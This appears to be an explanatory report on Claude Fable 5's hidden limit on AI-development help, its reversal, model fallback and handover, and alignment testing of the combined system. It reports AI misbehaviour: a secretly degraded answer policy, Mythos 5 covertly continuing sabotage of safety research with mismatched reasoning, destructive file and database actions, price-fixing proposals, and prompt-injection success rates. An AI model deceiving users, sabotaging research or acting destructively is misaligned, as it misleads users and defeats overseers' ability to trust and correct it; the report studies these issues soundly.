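Researchers outside Anthropic could partly measure the error rate themselves by rewording the same harmless question in several ways, sending each version many times, and repeating the test after every update. Adiniaev and colleagues propose a controlled follow-up of this kind that would also record the receiving model's answers. The results would need a date and a classifier version because Anthropic can change the error rate by adjusting the safety margin without renaming the model.

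## Whether users must be told

Adiniaev and colleagues could count Fable's switches on health questions because Claude's app showed a notice each time. Fable 5 also launched with a limit on requests about building frontier language models. Users got no notice when this limit applied, so nobody outside Anthropic could have counted how often it did. Anthropic disclosed the limit on June 9, 2026, the day of the release, and gave up the secrecy a day later after AI researchers protested.

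### A paragraph in a 319-page document

In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place because of a flag for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. It described the limit on Fable's help with AI development only in the system card. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would not be visible to users and that Fable would keep answering less effectively instead of falling back to a different model.

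Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. It could modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see. It could use a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which is extra training that adjusts only a small number of weights. In the passage, Anthropic doesn't specify which method it chose or how much worse the answers would be.

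Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all requests and every affected request came from them, Fable would have weakened about 30% of its answers to them. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests, the share would be 3%.

Under the limit, Fable itself would have written the weakened answers, and critics learned of this from Anthropic's own system card. Some news reports wrongly described the limit as a hidden switch to another model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic's documentation didn't mention it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also wrote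 that Fable would default to a less capable model. The confusion is understandable because Anthropic's remedy was a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

The distinction matters for disclosure. If Anthropic had used a hidden instruction or a steering vector, the label "Fable 5" would have been accurate even though Anthropic had deliberately made the answer worse. Fine-tuning is less clear-cut because changing even a few weights produces a slightly different model, though Anthropic could still have called it Fable 5.

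### Why Anthropic kept it hidden

Anthropic feared speeding up less careful developers, and the ban in its terms of service would not stop those most willing to break it. On June 10, a spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them (Quiroz-Gutierrez). The system card's explanation of the limit doesn't mention this reason, but one restricted task on Anthropic's current help page fits it well: writing kernels, the low-level programs that do a chip's calculations, for "certain non-standard chips".

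Anthropic defended the secrecy on separate grounds in a statement republished by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what sets it off, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which would let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

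The blogger thezvi found this logic sound but limited. A misuser who sees a switch learns that the request crossed the line, so the company has to draw the line well short of dangerous requests, and it then catches many harmless ones. Fable's biology checks at launch were visible, and so broad that they caught questions about cancer.

### Lambert, Ball and Howard

The critics all thought Anthropic was wrong, but they disagreed about what would put it right.

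Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, did not object in principle to the visible filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called them frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't built another classifier for AI research. The different treatment made him suspect that the hidden limit had more to do with protecting Anthropic's market position than with safety. He also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is by definition misaligned. He worried about what might come next, such as a model that silently interferes with a workplace because it considers the work unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had done nothing of the kind.

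Anthropic's standards give some support to this objection. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". That standard is about Claude's conduct, whereas here the company was withholding the information. But if Anthropic had given Claude a hidden instruction to answer badly, it would have been asking Claude to help mislead the user. A steering vector could have produced the same bad answer without Claude intending anything.

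Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, was concerned about the reputation of AI safety in general. Goldman quotes him as writing that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. He objected mainly to the secrecy. According to thezvi, Ball later credited Anthropic with correcting the mistake quickly and considered the remaining safeguards crude but basically necessary.

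Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, would have objected to the limit even if users had been told about it. Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back, which Howard said would both advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. He proposed that the lab with the top model agree not to use it for frontier research but give everyone else access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stay where it was. That seems too optimistic, because a rival could use the model to catch up and then overtake the leader. The proposal would also give the most help to the developers Anthropic was worried about. Still, Howard is right that Anthropic decides who may use its best model for this work and has exempted itself, and telling users about the limit would not change that.

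Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, thought the limit would hamper people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said it would not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work. Because the limit was hidden, a cancer researcher could not find out which of them was right.

Anthropic also had a partial defence that it didn't use. As thezvi pointed out, every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, because training makes models avoid certain subjects. Companies often don't know what their training has suppressed, so they could hardly announce each instance. The hidden limit was different because Anthropic's system would have detected a particular request and weakened the answer by design, so Anthropic could also have told the user.

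### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change on June 10, in statements to Fortune and WIRED. Flagged requests in the apps would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that people might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. On June 11, it replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in the revision list at the front.

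thezvi thought the speed of the reversal deserved top marks and the explanation much lower ones, since Anthropic could have taken more responsibility for how the mistake came about. Lambert added a note to his article praising the quick change, but wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

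Users had little time to try the new arrangement before Anthropic took Fable offline on June 12.

### What secrecy buys

A hidden limit can waste a misuser's time, an advantage that Anthropic didn't mention in its statement. Misusers who would look for help elsewhere if they saw a switch may instead spend weeks building on a subtly bad design. If the aim is to slow down a rival developer, a hidden limit could work better than turning it away.

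But an honest person flagged by mistake would waste the same weeks. The people most likely to notice a hidden limit are also the ones Anthropic most wanted to stop. A well-funded laboratory measures how fast its training code runs and has experts who can recognise poor advice. A student or a small company would be more likely to accept a weakened answer as Fable's best.

The limit was not entirely secret either. By describing it in the system card, Anthropic told any developer who read the news that Fable's help with training infrastructure might be unreliable. But users could not tell which answers the limit applied to, so misusers and everyone else could respond by distrusting all of Fable's work in this area.

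Suppose a laboratory asks Fable 1,000 questions about training infrastructure. The limit weakens 30 of the answers, and Fable gets another 50 wrong through ordinary mistakes. The laboratory can't tell the 30 from the 50, and it has to doubt all 1,000 because a weakened answer may look good until someone tests it. With a visible switch, the laboratory would know which 30 questions to take elsewhere and would need to check the other answers only for ordinary errors.

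thezvi made a similar comparison for all of Fable's traffic. Out of a million requests, Anthropic's estimate implies that Fable would secretly weaken about 300. If users came to suspect sabotage in 3% of requests, that would be 30,000 answers in doubt, a hundred for each one affected. A visible limit that was ten times as broad would switch 3,000 requests, and each of those users would know about it and still get an answer from Opus 4.8. The 3% is only thezvi's illustration, but suspicion could easily have spread that far. People on social media were already asserting that the true rate must be far above 0.03%, and Anthropic had no simple way to prove them wrong.

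The secrecy could also have made sabotage by the model harder to spot. In the system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research inside other AI companies. Such sabotage would look much like the hidden limit to an engineer at one of those companies. If Fable gave oddly bad advice about a training run, the engineer might attribute it to Anthropic's policy and not report possible evidence of a dangerous model.

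Later events weaken the claim that a visible limit has to be imprecise. By September 2026, Anthropic counted the classifier for frontier AI development as one of its three classifiers with the lowest false positive rates. Those rates depend on Anthropic's definition of a false positive, and its argument in June had been partly about speed, so three months of improvement doesn't refute it. But the improvement does suggest that secrecy mostly gave Anthropic time, which it could also have gained by accepting more mistaken flags for a few months, as it eventually did.

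### Apparent distress in the model

Anthropic also recorded concerns about how the hidden limit might affect the model. The company is unsure whether Claude has experiences that matter morally, and its system cards include a section on model welfare. When Anthropic revised the system card for Fable 5, it kept its account of two concerns about the original limit.

Early prototypes of the limit made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and the model showed apparent distress. Anthropic compared the behaviour to a pattern it had called "answer thrashing" in Claude Mythos Preview. It then tracked signs of distress in the model's outward behaviour and with probes. With the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the limit.

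Anthropic's other concern was that the limit might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by the launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later version, which hands the request to another model, but still had some concerns that Anthropic doesn't expect to resolve fully.

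This is weak evidence about welfare. Anthropic's account leaves out the objections, so readers can't judge how well Anthropic answered them, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked interviewers not to take its reports about itself at face value. But even someone who is sure that Claude feels nothing can learn from the failed prototypes that Anthropic had trouble making the model worse at one kind of task without disrupting its reasoning. A switch avoids that problem because it leaves both models unchanged.

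### Notices, labels and answers on request

Anthropic's reversal meant that Fable users would be told of each intervention, but a company can do this in several ways. The table compares the main ones, with the original limit as the lowest level of disclosure.

| Form of disclosure | Where it was used | What the user finds out | Who may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at each switch | Claude apps | That the model has changed | Someone away from the screen during a long task |
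| Label on the answer | Claude apps | Which model wrote this answer | Anyone who receives the text by copy and paste |
| Field in the API response | Claude API | Only what the developer's software passes on | Users of software that ignores the field |
| Answer if asked | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Which model is answering | Anyone who doesn't suspect a switch |
| General statement in a document | Fable 5's original limit on AI development | That some answers may be weaker | Everyone, as to which answers |

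With a notice, users learn of the switch before they rely on the answer and can go back to the requested model. A label remains in the conversation for anyone who returns a week later and wonders why one answer is worse than the rest. Claude's apps use both, so their users now get more information than any single method would provide.

Anthropic tells developers through the API which model answered and where one model took over from another. It also gives refusals for frontier AI development their own category. This is more detail than app users need, but people who use a developer's software may see none of it. Anthropic could require developers to pass on the model's name, although it would have trouble checking that they did.

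To learn of a switch in 2025, ChatGPT users had to notice that a reply seemed different, guess that another model might have written it, and ask. People who already distrusted the router would do that, but someone in distress probably wouldn't. OpenAI might reasonably have worried that a prominent notice would feel like a diagnosis to someone who had just confided something painful. A small label with the model's name would have avoided most of that problem, because it would have shown the switch without announcing what OpenAI thought of the message.

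How much a company should reveal about its reasons for switching is harder to decide. An exact explanation helps honest users rephrase a question or report a mistake, but it also helps misusers learn what gets flagged. Naming a broad category such as "biology" is a sensible compromise, because the user learns what kind of check flagged the message but not which words or patterns triggered it.

A general document is the weakest form of disclosure for any individual user, but it made the June dispute possible. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out of the system card, its critics might never have learned about the limit. Other companies could draw the wrong lesson from the dispute and write less in their own system cards.

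A requirement to name the model behind each answer would have exposed ChatGPT's silent switches in 2025, but not Fable's hidden limit, because Fable was still the model answering. A rule covering both would have to make a company tell users whenever it uses a safety check to change which model answers them or to make the answer worse.

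## What carries over when a second model takes over

Claude's apps notify users when Opus takes over from Fable, but the notice doesn't show how much of Fable's work Opus can see. That depends on when the flag came and on how the software receives the model's answers.

### When the flag comes

In the simplest case, the classifier flags a request before Fable has written anything. The API then sends the same request to the receiving model, which starts its answer from the beginning. The user waits a little longer because of the failed attempt.

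A flag can also come when part of the answer is already on the screen, because most chat software streams answers, showing the text while the model is still writing. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the streamed text stays in place and the receiving model continues from there. The only part of the unfinished answer it receives is the visible text. It doesn't receive Fable's reasoning or any tool call Fable had started, such as an instruction to run a program.

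Some software waits for the complete answer instead of streaming it. If a flag interrupts Fable in that case, the API discards the partial answer, and the receiving model starts the answer from the beginning without seeing it.

| When the flag comes | What the receiving model gets from the unfinished answer | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | There is nothing to pass on | An answer by the receiving model |
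| Partway through a streamed answer | The visible text | An answer that one model began and another finished |
| Partway through an answer that isn't streamed | Nothing | An answer by the receiving model |

An answer that one model starts and another finishes can go wrong in a way that neither model's own answer would. Suppose Fable writes that three settings could explain a crash, but has named only one when a flag triggers the switch to Opus. Opus then has to supply two more, and they may not be the ones Fable would have named.

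Web searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers are a partial exception. If Fable finished a search during the interrupted answer, Opus doesn't see the results while it completes that answer. But the results stay in the conversation, and the developer's software sends them back with the next message, so Opus can read them from then on.

### Reasoning that the second model can't read

The API returns Claude's reasoning to the developer as encrypted "thinking blocks", and Anthropic asks developers to send them back with each new message so that Claude has the full context.

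Each Claude model can read the thinking blocks of only some other models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, no permitted fallback model can read the thinking blocks of the model that refused. So when Opus takes over from Fable, the API leaves out all of Fable's reasoning, including reasoning from unflagged turns.

The restriction works in only one direction. If the conversation goes back to Fable, Fable can read both its own earlier reasoning and Opus's. The exception is the answer that the flag cut off, because Anthropic tells developers to delete that answer's reasoning from before the switch. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that the newest version, Fable 5.2, can use other models' reasoning when a conversation moves to it, but that no other model, not even Fable 5.1, can use Fable 5.2's.

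Whether or not Anthropic intended it, the rule that Opus can't read Fable's reasoning supports the case for switching to a weaker model. Otherwise, someone building an exploit would keep the stronger model's analysis after the switch. The rule also means that honest users lose that analysis.

Researchers have tried passing on more than text. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) describes a way to convert the calculations one model has stored about a conversation into a form that a related model can use. In a test on 100 conversations with two open Qwen models, the accuracy lost when the larger model handed over to the smaller grew by about a third of a percentage point per turn. The method is meant to save time, and a company that switches models for safety would have reason to be wary of passing on more than the text.

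### Why Claude stays with the second model

After a switch, the flagged text is still in the conversation, so the classifiers would probably stop Fable on the next message too.

Sticky routing avoids this. The API computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the conversation so far and stores it with the name of the model that answered. It doesn't store the messages. When the same organisation continues that conversation with fallback turned on, the API matches the fingerprint and sends the request straight to the receiving model.

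Because the record lasts only about an hour, a job paused in the evening and resumed the next morning may start on Fable, trigger the same flag and fall back again. The same could happen if the developer's software edits or shortens an early message, since the fingerprint would no longer match. Different models can also end up handling different parts of one task. An agent, a model that works through a task by itself, may give pieces of the work to subagents that have their own conversations. Anthropic warns developers that the fallback setting doesn't carry over to subagents' calls, so a subagent may return a refusal while the main agent continues on Opus.

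In the apps, the model picker keeps the conversation on the second model, as sticky routing does, but with no time limit. Anthropic says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps users return to Fable without triggering the same flag.

In 2025, ChatGPT's router judged each message separately. Users got their chosen model back right after a flagged message, but one flagged message in the middle of a conversation changed the model twice, whereas on Claude the model usually changes only once.

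### A coding task flagged at turn 27

In another invented example, a programmer asks Fable to find out why an image viewer crashes on certain files and fix it. The programmer uses a coding tool that streams its answers and has fallback turned on. On each turn, Fable thinks, runs a command or edits a file, and reads the result. By turn 26 it has traced the crash to a memory error, tried one repair that broke a test, and begun a better one. On turn 27, the average turn on which the classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, Fable writes that it will confirm the diagnosis with a deliberately damaged image and starts a tool call to create one. A file made to trigger a memory error can look like the beginning of an exploit, so the classifier flags the request and Opus 4.8 takes over.

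| Part of the work | Does Opus have it? |
|---|---|
| The programmer's request and Fable's visible messages | Yes |
| The commands from the first 26 turns and their results | Yes |
| The files Fable has edited | Yes, on the programmer's computer |
| Fable's sentence about making a damaged image | Yes |
| The tool call that would have created the image | No |
| Explanations that Fable considered and ruled out in its reasoning | No |
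| Fable's reasons for the new repair, and its remaining plan | Only what it wrote in a message or a file |

Opus can see that Fable changed a function on turn 14 and changed it back on turn 19, with a failed test in between. It can't see that Fable also suspected the change would slow down large images. Opus might therefore fix the failed test and bring back the slow version.

More of this would have carried over if the programmer had asked Fable to keep short notes on its findings as it worked, in a file Opus could read. The notes would have to stick to findings, because asking for a running log of Claude's reasoning can trigger the classifier that detects attempts to extract it.

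### Remembering the task

People who want an assistant to stay consistent after a switch may want it to remember the task, work as well as before, or act on the same values. A switch can affect each of these differently.

The clearest evidence on memory comes from an experiment in *Handoff Debt*. KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had a successor, sometimes the same model, continue from the same files. Some successors got only the files, while others also got the full log or a set of notes.

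When the successor was the same Qwen model, it needed a median of 99 steps with the files alone and 41 with the log. The same model did both halves of the work, so a difference in ability can't explain this gap. The successor spent the extra steps rediscovering what its predecessor had already found. The log had a smaller effect on the share of tasks solved, which was 46.4% with the files alone and 52.5% with the log. Notes cut the number of steps by about 45%, nearly as much as the log did.

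Successors that received only the files took the most steps when the switch came just after the first model had responded to a failed test. The files showed the first model's change, but not which test had failed or why the model had made the change.

After a fallback, Opus gets nearly the full log, without the reasoning. The files-only condition is more like abandoning a flagged conversation and starting a new one in the same project folder. These results suggest that memory loss after an ordinary fallback is moderate, and that it slows the work more than it reduces the success rate.

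### Working as well as before

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a stronger model's ability remains when a weaker one finishes its work. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects with tests that show whether a repair works. Claude Opus 4.7 handed over to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in one pair, and GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to GPT-5.6 Luna in the other. The researchers switched models at seven different points, the latest at about the median length of the first model's runs. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

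| How the models did the work | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Weaker model takes over with the edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model takes over with the files and the stronger model's summary | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Weaker model takes over with the files and the full history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

With the full history, Haiku kept about half of Opus's advantage and Luna kept 79% of Sol's. With only the files, they kept 28% and 53%. A fallback from Fable is probably between these conditions, because the full history in the experiment included the first model's reasoning.

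The weaker model kept less of the stronger model's advantage when the hard part came after the switch. In a separate test, users revealed their requirements bit by bit, as people often do in a chat. The weaker Claude model kept only 31% of the stronger one's advantage, because the switch happened before the last requirement arrived.

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that timing also mattered when strong models handed over to a small open one, Qwen 3.8 27B. GPT-5.6 Sol alone solved 68.1% of 113 long programming tasks. When it handed over 30% of the way through its usual run, the two models together solved 56.6%. When it handed over 60% of the way through, they solved 67.3%.

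The researchers then looked at tasks that Qwen failed after an earlier handover but completed after a later one. By the later point, the strong model had usually produced a working draft, tested it and narrowed down what was left to do. In one task, Qwen found the peaks in a spectrum only when it took over after the strong model had worked out the units of the horizontal axis. In another, the strong model had only located the fault in a data compressor, and Qwen fixed it.

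Li and colleagues wanted to save money, so they trained a detector to choose a good moment for the handover. A safety classifier acts on the content of the conversation, so it may interrupt an honest user at a bad moment. The programmer with the image viewer, for example, had a diagnosis by turn 27 but not a finished repair.

In both studies, weaker models did better after a strong start, so Fable's work before a flag may help an attacker even after Opus takes over. If that work closed a quarter of the gap between Opus's ExploitBench score (40% of the milestones) and Mythos 5's (78%), Opus would reach about 50%. The quarter is only an illustration, and the real share could be smaller, because repairing software is different from attacking it and the flags came early in the task.

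Returning to the stronger model may not restore its full ability either. When Ganz and colleagues let the weaker model begin and gave the stronger one the full history, the stronger model recovered less than half of its usual advantage in both pairs. When it received only the edited files, it recovered 64% in the Claude pair and 84% in the GPT pair. The weaker model's mistakes in the history had probably misled it. Someone who wants to return to Fable after a long stretch with Opus might therefore do better to open a new conversation with the same files, although the experiment didn't include tasks that switched models twice.

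In ordinary conversation, the effect of switching depends heavily on which models are involved. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had nine models write the last answer in each other's conversations. They compared each model's scores with its scores when it had written every answer itself. On a test of instructions that accumulate over three turns, the change ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano, a small model, took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that gain may reflect Sonnet's better handling of the earlier turns, which also affected the score.

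In a second test, the models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout, but some still followed an earlier model's mistaken answer instead of going back to the text. About a quarter of the model pairs in each test showed a statistically significant change. The two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, showed none in either direction. This is mildly reassuring for a switch from Fable to Opus, though the researchers measured only one answer after each switch.

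The results also raise the possibility that a careful reply in ChatGPT influenced GPT-4o when it resumed the conversation. But these tests measured reading and instruction-following, and a model could copy another's format without copying its judgement about a person in distress.

### Acting on the same values

Anthropic trains Fable and Opus towards the same constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave. The system card for Fable 5 compares five Claude models on 15 aspects of this document, including honesty and avoiding harm, using about 1,000 simulated conversations for each model. Mythos 5 was best or statistically tied for best on every aspect. The comparison included Opus 4.8, so Fable's users have little reason to expect better principles from Opus. However, another Claude model did the scoring and may have favoured behaviour like its own.

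The models differ in some situations. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 run competing vending machine businesses in a simulation. Only Fable proposed fixing prices with its competitors.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test closer to a handover, in which it gave models transcripts of an AI agent that had already begun to compromise safety research and recorded whether they continued. Mythos 5 actively continued in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 continued and the transcript included reasoning, its own reasoning didn't match its output in 69% of cases, which AISI treats as covert behaviour. In a separate test without such a transcript, Mythos 5 never compromised the research.

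These results suggest that if a switch from Fable to Opus 4.8 happened during such sabotage, Opus would nearly always stop. Switching back to Fable would return the conversation to the more susceptible model, but this would matter only if the conversation already contained sabotage. The results don't show that switching models makes sabotage more or less likely in general. AISI constructed the harmful transcripts artificially and didn't compare models continuing their own work with models continuing another model's.

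The exact percentages are also uncertain. In separate results, AISI reports a rate of 7% for Mythos Preview, compared with 2% in the system card, so the figure may depend on the version of the test or model. The comparison also leaves out Opus 5, which now receives Fable's flagged biology requests, though Anthropic reports no new concerning alignment properties in it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so a newer figure for the Mythos models may be slow to appear.

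Anthropic's own test of recklessness used coding transcripts in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. Anthropic cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and let several models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to do wider damage. Anthropic deliberately chose situations that had already gone wrong, and it flags such behaviour in only 1–2% of sessions.

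In earlier experiments of this kind, Anthropic had found that models were more likely to act destructively when they continued their own transcripts. It attributes this to selection effects. Transcripts in which Opus 4.6 went wrong are a collection of situations that Opus 4.6 handles badly, so it will probably do worse on them than an equally capable model that has trouble with other situations. Anthropic therefore used transcripts from several models and averaged the results.

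The finding doesn't show that models become more careful when they take over someone else's work. A different model might avoid a particular mistake because it has different weaknesses. But Anthropic's classifiers flag restricted subjects, not mistakes such as an agent being about to delete the wrong files, so a switch would happen in time to prevent one only by chance.

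## Whether safety tests still describe the system people use

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran most of these tests on Mythos 5, the version without the extra classifiers. The public uses a system made up of that model, an older model that Anthropic had tested separately, and classifiers that decide which of the two answers. Good results for each model are evidence about the whole system, but testing all the parts together could still give different results.

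### What Anthropic tested before the release

The largest alignment test was an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions. In each session, an AI investigator set up a situation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and another model judged the responses. Anthropic ran the audit on Mythos 5, and most of its alignment assessment gives no results for Fable 5. Anthropic also left the classifiers off when it tested how the model behaves as an agent, because they would have made it hard to tell the model's own response from the effect of the safeguards.

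That is a sound reason. If a classifier blocked every dangerous request in a test, testers wouldn't learn how the model would have responded, which matters whenever a classifier misses such a request. Results for the model without classifiers also stay valid when Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

For its risk assessment, Anthropic needed to know how Fable would behave in use. It considered whether a misaligned model, once generally released, could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic described Fable's behaviour as generally "a mixture" of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. It had already assessed Opus 4.8 in an earlier system card, so it looked only for new risks from Mythos 5 and did not measure the mixture itself.

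The share of answers that comes from each model varies by user. In the launch announcement, which Interconnects quotes, Anthropic said that Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. The great majority of sessions have no fallback, so the tests of Mythos 5 are the right ones for most people. But a security researcher whose work sets off the classifiers every day gets many answers from Opus, and also needs to know how Opus behaves.

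A switch can make the assistant safer in one setting and less safe in another. Anthropic tested both models against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. With Anthropic's usual defences on, 0.41% of attempts in coding tasks succeeded against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In web browsing tasks, the rates were 6.5% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic then developed new defences that stopped all the browser attacks on Mythos 5, so that gap may have closed.

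A test result labelled "Fable 5" can come from one model or two. Andon Labs' vending machine simulations never triggered a fallback, so they tested only the model that Fable shares with Mythos. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable's attempts switched to Opus partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026).

### The audit with the classifiers on

Anthropic also ran a smaller audit of the whole system. It tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 behind the misuse classifiers it was using in early June, and let Fable fall back to another model as usual. A version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests tried to get help with misuse and also scored the results. It ran about 440 investigations per model, each limited to 50 actions.

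Fable switched to Opus in more than half of the transcripts, and overall it appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. This is the most direct evidence that joining the two models did not create an obvious new weakness, since an investigator trying to misuse the pair had less success than one who had only Opus. But Anthropic doesn't report separate scores for answers before and after a switch, so it's unclear whether the switches helped, had no effect or slightly reduced the benefit.

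The audit covers only attempts at misuse, so it leaves out people whom the classifiers flag by mistake. If Opus takes over from Fable partway through fixing a program, it might claim to have tested a repair that neither model tested, or ignore a restriction the user set at the beginning. Anthropic's main audit already scores single models on false claims of completion, ignored constraints and reckless use of tools. It could score the first few answers after a switch on the same measures.

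The limit of 50 actions also excludes the longest tasks, in which a switch may leave the most unfinished work. The audit used a different judge from the main one, so readers can't directly compare its scores with those for Mythos 5 running without classifiers.

### Fuller tests of later models

Anthropic ran broader audits of the full system for two later releases.

| System | Date in 2026 | Investigations per model | What Anthropic tested | Result |
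|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | About 440 | Attempts at misuse | Less susceptible than Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | July | About 1,000 | A wider range of behaviour | Worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures |
| Fable 5.1 | September | About 720 | A wider range of behaviour, in conversations with simulated tools | Slightly worse on several measures because of fallback |

The June and July results are consistent because Anthropic made different comparisons. In June it compared Fable's full system with older models. In July it also compared the full system with the requested model alone, and found that switching made some scores worse. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is better aligned than Opus 4.8 on almost every measure, so a fallback moves the conversation to a less aligned model.

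Anthropic argues that the whole system is still safer because Opus 4.8 can give less effective help with an attack, even though it may be slightly more willing to help. Anthropic says that at such low scores, measures such as "disallowed cyberoffense" mostly show whether a model is willing to help a little, not how dangerous its help would be. Opus 5 with fallback also scored better on that measure than earlier Claude models.

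The argument is convincing for misuse, where the harm depends on what the model can do, but it doesn't apply to users with innocent requests. If the classifiers flag a programmer's message by mistake and the replacement model is more likely to overlook instructions, its inability to build a strong exploit doesn't help the programmer. Anthropic considers the regressions small, so most people probably wouldn't notice them, but they affect the people whose messages the classifiers flag.

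In tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent flagged messages to the same model its apps use for each subject. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because Mythos 5.1 lacked both the cyber classifiers and the fallback. A cleaner test would give both versions the same classifiers and let only one switch.

This audit also left out the sessions in which a model works with real tools on an isolated computer. The investigator made up the result of every command, so there was no half-edited project for Opus to take over. Anthropic lists very long tasks and work involving several agents among the blind spots of its standard audit, and a handover could cause trouble in both.

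AISI used no external classifiers when it tested Opus 5's tendency to undermine safety research, so its results also describe the model alone.

### Recording which model answered

Outside testers can study the pair of models only if they know which one wrote each answer. Many use Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing AI models. According to *Fallbacks*, a page in its documentation, Inspect stores the requested model and the model that answered, counts the fallbacks in each test item, and marks the point in the transcript where one model took over from the other.

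Sticky routing makes it harder to tell which model answered a turn. According to Anthropic's billing guide, the response has no fallback marker when the API sends a later turn straight to the receiving model. In a 40-turn conversation that switched at turn 10, a tester who looked only for markers would find one switch and might attribute the 30 turns after it to Fable. Inspect records those turns as fallbacks too.

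If a tester hasn't set up fallback, a refusal usually scores zero, so it looks the same in the results as a task the model tried and failed. This can mislead in either direction. For example, a zero on a hacking test may reflect a good classifier rather than a weak model. Inspect has an option to report refusals as errors instead.

After a successful fallback, the API doesn't report which category of classifier stopped the first model, so even a tester who keeps careful records may have to guess whether it was the cyber check or the biology check. Inspect lists Opus 4.8 as the only model allowed to take over from Fable 5, but Claude's apps now send Fable's biology questions to Opus 5. If that list is current, a biology test run through Inspect measures a different pair of models from the one app users get.

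According to an Anthropic guide that Hyrax (2026) quotes, only the subagent that hits a refusal switches to Opus, so testers also have to check subagents separately. Testers often use a language model to grade transcripts, and this grader can switch too. If the grader is Fable, its classifiers may flag a transcript that contains exploit code, and Opus would then grade that transcript while Fable graded the others. Testers can check for this because Inspect includes graders in its count of fallbacks.

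### How the score moves when only the classifier changes

Publishers of benchmarks had to decide in June whether an answer from Opus should count towards Fable's score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes four responses.

| Tester | Treatment of answers from Opus 4.8 | Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted them as Fable's | 64.9 on its index, in first place |
| Vals AI | Published one score with them and one that counted refusals as failures | 75.14% and 74.92% on its main index |
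| Agents' Last Exam | Reported tasks without a switch separately | 22.8% on those tasks, 22.0% overall |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days | None |

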